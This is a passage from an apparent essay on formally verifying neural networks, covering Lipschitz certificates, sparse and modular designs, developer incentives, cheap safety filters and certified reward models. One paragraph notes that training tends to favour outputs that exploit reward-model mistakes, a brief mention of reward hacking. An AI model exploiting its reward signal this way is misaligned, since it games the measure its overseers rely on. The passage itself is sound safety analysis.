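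The main weakness is that a proof has to assume the worst about any part of the weights that no explanation covers, and the errors compound as more components interact. Nobody has shown that the method works on a model with many layers, and a frontier model has no task description as exact as "output the largest number".

### Sparse and modular designs

A network with fewer connections is easier to verify. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) set many weights to zero, and this alone made some intractable verification problems solvable. They also trained ReLUs to stay either on or off throughout the norm ball, which left the verifier fewer cases to check and made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

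For language models, the closest evidence is about understanding how models work, rather than proving properties of them. Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights are zero, and could trace how these models performed several simple tasks (*Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, 2025). Sparser models were easier to understand but less capable. Making the models larger improved this trade-off, but keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remained difficult.

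In a modular system, a verifier could prove something about each part and then combine the results. This requires specifying what each part may pass to the next, but learned modules exchange long lists of numbers with no agreed meaning. Many current language models also route each token to a few expert networks, which makes Lipschitz bounds harder to obtain because a tiny change can switch experts and make the output jump.

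### What developers might give up

Quadrupling training costs would be hard to justify for a general-purpose assistant, because its users can switch to a more capable competitor. The cost would be easier to bear if every developer had to pay it, but a regulator would first need a guarantee worth requiring, and one that covers only tiny changes to embeddings is unlikely to qualify.

A developer may also have too little incentive to certify its models. Suppose a certificate lowers the yearly chance of a £1 billion accident by one in 10,000. It is worth £100,000 a year to society, but only £10,000 to a developer who would pay a tenth of the damage. Liability rules or insurance requirements could narrow that difference, and they would work better if outsiders could check the certificates. To check a Lipschitz certificate, an auditor would need permission to see the model's weights.

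There is much less pressure for components to match the best model. If a filter uses 1% as much compute as the main model, increasing the filter's compute tenfold raises the total by about 9%. The filter needs a low false-alarm rate but no other capability. Developers do seem willing to use such filters, since Anthropic's classifiers against weapons requests became practical once the increase in refusals of ordinary traffic fell below half a percentage point.

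Reward models are another plausible early use. Customers never see them, they can run slowly, and training persistently favors outputs that exploit their mistakes. A modest loss of ordinary accuracy could also be acceptable in narrow perception systems for medicine or transport, if cases that fail certification go to a person. But the best LipNeXt still misclassifies 43% of unaltered ImageNet pictures, and a hospital would gain little from proof that small changes to an image won't alter such a classifier's wrong answers.
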